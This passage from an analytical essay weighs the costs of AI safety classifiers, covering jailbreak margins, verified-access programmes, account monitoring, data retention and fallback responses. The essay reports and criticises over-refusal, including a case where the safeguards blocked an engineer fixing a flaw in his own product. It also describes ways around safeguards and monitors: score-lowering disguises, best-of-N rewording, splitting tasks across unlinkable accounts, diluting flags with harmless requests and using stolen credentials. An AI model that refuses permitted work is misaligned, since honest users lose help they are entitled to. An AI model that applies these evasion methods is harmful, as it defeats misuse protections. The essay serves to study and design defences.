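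The margin also protects against jailbreaks, which a calculation based on fixed scores leaves out. Suppose each extra point on a classifier's scale doubles the odds that a request is harmful. A request for malware scores 15, and an attacker's disguise lowers the score to 11. The disguised request gets past a threshold of 13. Lowering the threshold to 10 adds a margin of 3 points, so the classifier blocks the request, but it also blocks every harmless request that scores between 10 and 13. Anthropic wrote in June that every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 had got only into the margin or slightly beyond it. A margin makes jailbreaks harder but doesn't rule them out, since a disguise that took off 6 points would get past both thresholds.

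Some critics feared that the safeguards were too weak. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that Anthropic had judged the unprotected model too dangerous for public release. If attackers could easily get around the safeguards, Fable 5 might pose the same danger. At launch, Anthropic reported that over 1,000 hours of outside testing had produced no universal jailbreak, but that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short initial test. If a determined attacker can get through, the margin stops only less capable attackers, while harmless users still face all the refusals it causes.

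Others suspected that safety wasn't the only motive. The Decoder reports that many forum users saw the block on AI development as anticompetitive. Anthropic's terms already forbade customers from using Claude to build competing models, and the launch system card listed enforcing those terms as a reason for the safeguard. The classifier therefore also prevents commercial harm to Anthropic, which a user who wants to train a model has no reason to count as a harm.

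The case for a wide margin is stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. A biological attack could kill enormous numbers of people, while a delay in answering a student's question does little damage. In cybersecurity, a needless refusal can make an attack more likely by stopping a defender from finding a flaw before an attacker does. Anthropic accepts that finding and responsibly disclosing vulnerabilities does more good than harm, and it moved its policy closer to that view by allowing Fable 5.1 to search source code.

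The August retraining supports both sides to some extent. Anthropic had promised to narrow its safeguards and did so within two months, which makes its claim that the margin was temporary more believable. But if the new classifier catches nearly as much misuse as the old one, most of the biology fallbacks in June and July prevented almost no misuse and happened because Anthropic released the model before the classifier was ready.

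Anthropic has reported that its interventions fell by 85% in biology and 60% in cybersecurity, but not how many there were or how many harmful requests they stopped. An 85% cut could be a drop from 100 needless refusals for each harmful request to 15, or from 10,000 to 1,500. Without those numbers, outsiders can't tell how much worse Anthropic considers missing a harmful request than refusing a harmless one, so they can't judge whether the margin is too wide.

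## Other ways to limit the damage: verified users, evidence over time and milder responses

A developer who can't make a classifier more accurate can still reduce the damage from its false alarms. The right response to an alarm also depends on how common threats are among the people the classifier screens, how much evidence the developer gathers before acting, and how badly the response affects a harmless user. The developer has some control over all three.

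### Splitting users into groups with different base rates

Suppose an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 1,000. In a group where 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the odds after an alarm are 1/999 × 1,000, so about half of the alarms are real. In a group where 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, only about 1% are. A developer who can tell the groups apart can act on alarms in the first group and ignore them in the second.

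Identity checks separate users with evidence that isn't in the request. An attacker and a hired security tester may type the same words, but the tester can name an employer or show a professional certificate. Suppose 1 in 100 people who ask for a working exploit is an attacker. Half of the honest ones complete an identity check, and 1% of the attackers manage to pass it. The odds of harm are then:

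verified users: 1/99 × 0.01/0.5 = 1/4,950

unverified users: 1/99 × 0.99/0.5 = 1/50

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a needless refusal, the developer should block requests whose odds of being malicious are above 1 in 1,000. Without the check, the developer would have to block everyone who asks, but the check lets it answer the half of honest users who are verified. The odds that an unverified user is malicious only double, because the other half of the honest users are still in that group.

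The benefit disappears if too many attackers get verified. If 5% of them do, the odds for a verified user rise to 1 in 990, and the developer should block verified users too.

### What the access programmes offer and require

Anthropic was already exempting some users from its classifiers in 2025, after checking by hand that their organisations were legitimate and secure. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a trial of identity-based access in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). By April it planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026).

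Both companies now offer several levels of access. The table draws on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) and on what OpenAI tells applicants to its Daybreak programme.

| Level | Who can apply | What it allows | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that a flaw is real | Identity or business check, secure login |
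| Anthropic, Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits | Proof of expertise, background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Anthropic, Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | Testing critical systems such as power grids | In-depth review together with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Adults and organisations | Fewer refusals of defensive work, though generally not on the newest models | Review of identity and intended use |
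| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, plus some specialised cybersecurity models | Review of the organisation |

A testing firm qualifies for Anthropic's Red Team level with an industry accreditation or a recent public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm that has neither must have at least two certified testers, a business registration at least a year old and evidence of recent work for a client.

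Approval doesn't remove every safeguard. Anthropic forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data at all levels, and warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work. Daybreak is off by default, so an approved user gets the standard refusals until someone turns it on. Both companies limit ordinary approval to a customer's own security work. Anthropic requires a separate application from firms that want to use the access for clients.

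Anthropic and OpenAI have separate programmes for biologists. Anthropic offers verified life scientists its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with looser biology safeguards. Mythos matters most to them, because the public Fable models still pass professional biology questions to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the latest Mythos is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, and verified biologists and security teams can apply to use it. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions with service agreements. They get more detailed answers on dual-use subjects, but the models still block help with weapons and OpenAI still monitors for abuse.

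### What verification costs, and whom it leaves out

Verification mostly requires a one-time effort from honest users and spares them repeated refusals. That effort is worthwhile for a security tester whom the classifiers block every day, but not for a programmer who needs help with a flaw twice a year. The programmer is likely to stay unverified and keep getting refusals.

techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) is an engineer's account of this problem. Claude Code found a security flaw in the engineer's own product that needed a one-line fix, but the safeguards then stopped the work. The engineer objected to waiting several business days, handing over a passport and giving up any exemption from data retention with no guarantee of approval. The openly available model GLM 5.3 confirmed the flaw and helped fix it.

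Some of these objections are stronger than others. Anthropic now aims to decide on Defense applications within two days, and organisations already exempt from data retention can keep that exemption for internal work. But Red Team applications have a two-week target and are taking longer because of high demand. The identity check can also be intrusive. Applicants may have to take a live selfie as well as show an identity document, and Windows Report's *Anthropic May Require Some Claude Users to Verify Identity With Government IDs* says that Anthropic may create and store a template of their face.

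The engineer also argues that criminals don't apply for approval, because they can use models without safeguards. That argument is good for tasks an open model could do, such as this one, but weaker for work that only the most capable models can do.

Some honest users can't qualify. Individuals can't apply for either company's Red level, and OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations could use Mythos 5.1 when it came out in September. In October, Anthropic said it considers the laws where an applicant operates and the risk that someone could force the applicant to share its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

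Such rules judge applicants partly by the base rate of their group. They may reduce misuse, but an honest tester in a country that Anthropic considers risky cannot change the group's record.

Verification can also go wrong. OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak users because of a technical fault in its checks. It apologised and invited them to apply again, but didn't promise to restore their access.

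The most serious weakness of verification is that an attacker can use someone else's approval. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempted misuse involved credentials stolen from business customers. A thief with a verified account gets the looser safeguards and the owner's good reputation.

Many of the conditions therefore protect the account after approval. Anthropic's Defense users must replace their API keys, the codes that let programs use the model, at least every seven days, so a stolen key soon stops working. From 15 December 2026 they can't use long-lived keys. OpenAI requires individuals to have a physical security key whose login secret nobody can copy to another device. These measures don't stop an approved employee from misusing access, so both companies also monitor verified users.

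### Adding up evidence from several requests

Monitoring an account over time can turn weak alarms into strong evidence. If the alarms are independent, the logarithms of their likelihood ratios add up, as the weights do in an antivirus heuristic. With base-10 logarithms, a base rate of 1 in 100,000 gives a starting score of about −5. An alarm with a likelihood ratio of 10 adds 1, so five such alarms bring the score to about 0, which means roughly even odds.

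Requests that raise no alarm are evidence too. A classifier that flags half of an attacker's requests and 5% of a harmless user's has a likelihood ratio of 10 when it raises an alarm. When it doesn't, the ratio is 0.5/0.95, or 0.53, which subtracts 0.28 from the score. Someone with five flags in five requests has about an even chance of being an attacker, but if the five flags came in 20 requests, the chance is about 1 in 15,000. A rule that counts only flags will eventually catch every heavy user, because a harmless person who sends 100 requests gets five flags on average.

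An attacker can exploit this by mixing in harmless requests. If attackers often do so, the calculation overstates how reassuring an unflagged request is.

Adding up flags fails badly when the classifier keeps making the same mistake. Suppose its 5% false-alarm rate comes entirely from biologists, who make up 5% of harmless users and trigger it with every request. Five flags in a row then occur for 5% of harmless users but for only 0.5⁵, or 3%, of attackers. The true likelihood ratio is about 0.6, so the five flags make it slightly less likely that the user is an attacker. A system that treated the flags as independent would calculate a 50% chance that the user is an attacker, and almost 100% after five more days with one flagged question each.

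One remedy is to count repeated flags of the same kind only once until someone has checked them. Flags of different kinds are more informative if no single innocent explanation covers them all. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* includes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. A person asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access and which security tools can detect it. Each conversation looks like ordinary research, but together they may suggest an attack, although someone hired to test the company's security might ask the same questions.

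The developer also has to know which requests belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that an attacker can split a task among accounts that the service can't connect, and that harmless requests can look like an attack if the service wrongly groups them together.

### How long to wait before acting

Collecting more evidence takes time, and a real attacker can do damage in the meantime. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* (Ögüt, Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, 2008) studies this problem. So few users are hackers that acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring every signal makes the detector useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies, which set how long to wait after a signal before acting on it.

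They found the best waiting time with stochastic dynamic programming, a method for choosing a sequence of actions when the future is uncertain. Because that policy is hard to use in many real situations, they also derived a simpler, myopic one. In their simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the best policy. It also did better than commonly used rules, including "m-strike" policies, which act after a fixed number of signals.

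Waiting for more evidence can cost less than acting on the first alarm. In a simplified example, suppose locking out a harmless user costs $100 and an intruder does $1,000 of damage an hour. If an alarm has a 1% chance of being real, the average cost is $10 for waiting an hour and $99 for locking the account immediately. If further alarms raise the chance to 20%, the average cost is $200 for waiting another hour and $80 for locking the account.

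Waiting for more evidence helps when harm builds up gradually, as when an intruder explores a network, but much less when a single answer from an AI model could do most of the harm. A weapons classifier therefore has to classify each exchange as it happens, though account monitoring can still stop someone who tries one jailbreak after another.

### Keeping the data that monitoring needs

A company can compare a user's requests over time only if it keeps them. Many business customers had contracts for zero data retention, under which the AI company deletes their prompts and answers after processing them. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days for its most capable models. At launch, the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements and customers couldn't opt out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026).

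Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps rewording a prompt, hundreds of times if necessary, until one version gets through. A classifier that sees only the successful attempt misses the attack, which is obvious from the earlier failures. By default, no employee can read the stored conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log records their access. Anthropic deletes the rest after 30 days, apart from anything the law requires it to keep.

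The policy burdens every customer it covers, including those who never trigger an alarm. The Next Web reports that Anthropic predicted it "will be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Banks and hospitals may have promised clients that nobody else would hold their data. A patient attacker can also spread requests over more than 30 days.

Both companies have since designed systems that compare requests without showing their staff the content. Anthropic's version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, can store the data in the customer's cloud account. Automated systems search it for patterns of misuse and send alarms directly to the customer. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system called Private Safety Processing. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of the suspected misuse, and uses that to decide whether to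 act against the account.

These designs differ in who can correct a false alarm. In Anthropic's design, the customer's security team reviews the alarm and probably knows whether a colleague had permission to test a system. This review works well against stolen credentials, but much less well if the customer is the attacker. OpenAI can act against a dishonest customer, but its staff can't read the conversation to check whether the alarm was correct. An honest customer who wants to appeal may have to share the data the system was meant to keep private.

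### Making each alarm cheaper

A system can respond to an alarm without refusing the request. The response it chooses affects both the harm to wrongly flagged users and the protection against real threats.

| Response | Cost to a harmless user | Protection against a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | No answer | The model gives no help with that request |
| Fallback to a weaker model | A possibly worse answer | Withholds only the help that the weaker model can't give |
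| Delay for a second check | A wait | Nearly as good as a refusal if the check is accurate and finishes before the answer appears |
| Warning | An interruption | Deters some people but doesn't stop a determined attacker |
| Later human review | Some loss of privacy | Too late for the first answer, but can stop later ones |

Companies combine these responses. OpenAI tells Daybreak users that its systems may still block, slow or reroute their requests. Delays are particularly useful against attackers who rely on trial and error. If each alarm causes a one-minute pause, a single false alarm delays a harmless user by a minute, while 100 alarms delay an attacker by more than an hour and a half.

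The cost rule can compare these responses if F is the harm each response does to a harmless user and M is only the harm it prevents. Suppose a classifier flags 10,000 requests, of which 5 are harmful. Suppose also that a needless refusal does 1 unit of harm and an unprevented harmful answer does 1,000. Falling back to a weaker model prevents 90% of the harm, and it does only 0.2 units of harm to a harmless user because the weaker model's answer is nearly as good.

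| Response to all 10,000 flags | Cost to harmless users | Remaining harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Refuse | 9,995 | 0 | 9,995 |
| Fall back | 1,999 | 500 | 2,499 |

Refusing these requests does more damage than ignoring the alarms, but falling back to the weaker model halves the total damage. All three cases use the same classifier, with a precision of 0.05%.

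Switching to a weaker model works well only if that model answers harmless requests nearly as well as the stronger one but helps much less with harmful requests. Vals AI's science test suggests that the loss on harmless requests can be small, because Fable 5 still ranked second when the weaker model's replacement answers counted. Anthropic justifies its biology fallback by saying that Opus 5 can't help a malicious user as much as Fable 5 can.

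That was not always true in cybersecurity. Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to find. If the weaker model helps an attacker just as much, the fallback in the example prevents nothing, and the total rises to 6,999, which is worse than ignoring the alarms.

A milder response also justifies a lower threshold, so it may not reduce the total burden on harmless users. With these values, a refusal is worthwhile when the odds of harm exceed 1/1,000, and a fallback when they exceed 0.2/900, or 1/4,500. The better alarm system from the inspection experiment has a d′ of 2.6. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, replacing its refusals with fallbacks and resetting the threshold to match raises the share of harm prevented from 32% to 49%, but it also raises the false-alarm rate from 0.11% to 0.64%. Each false alarm burdens a user a fifth as much, but there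 are about six times as many, so harmless users as a group end up slightly worse off.
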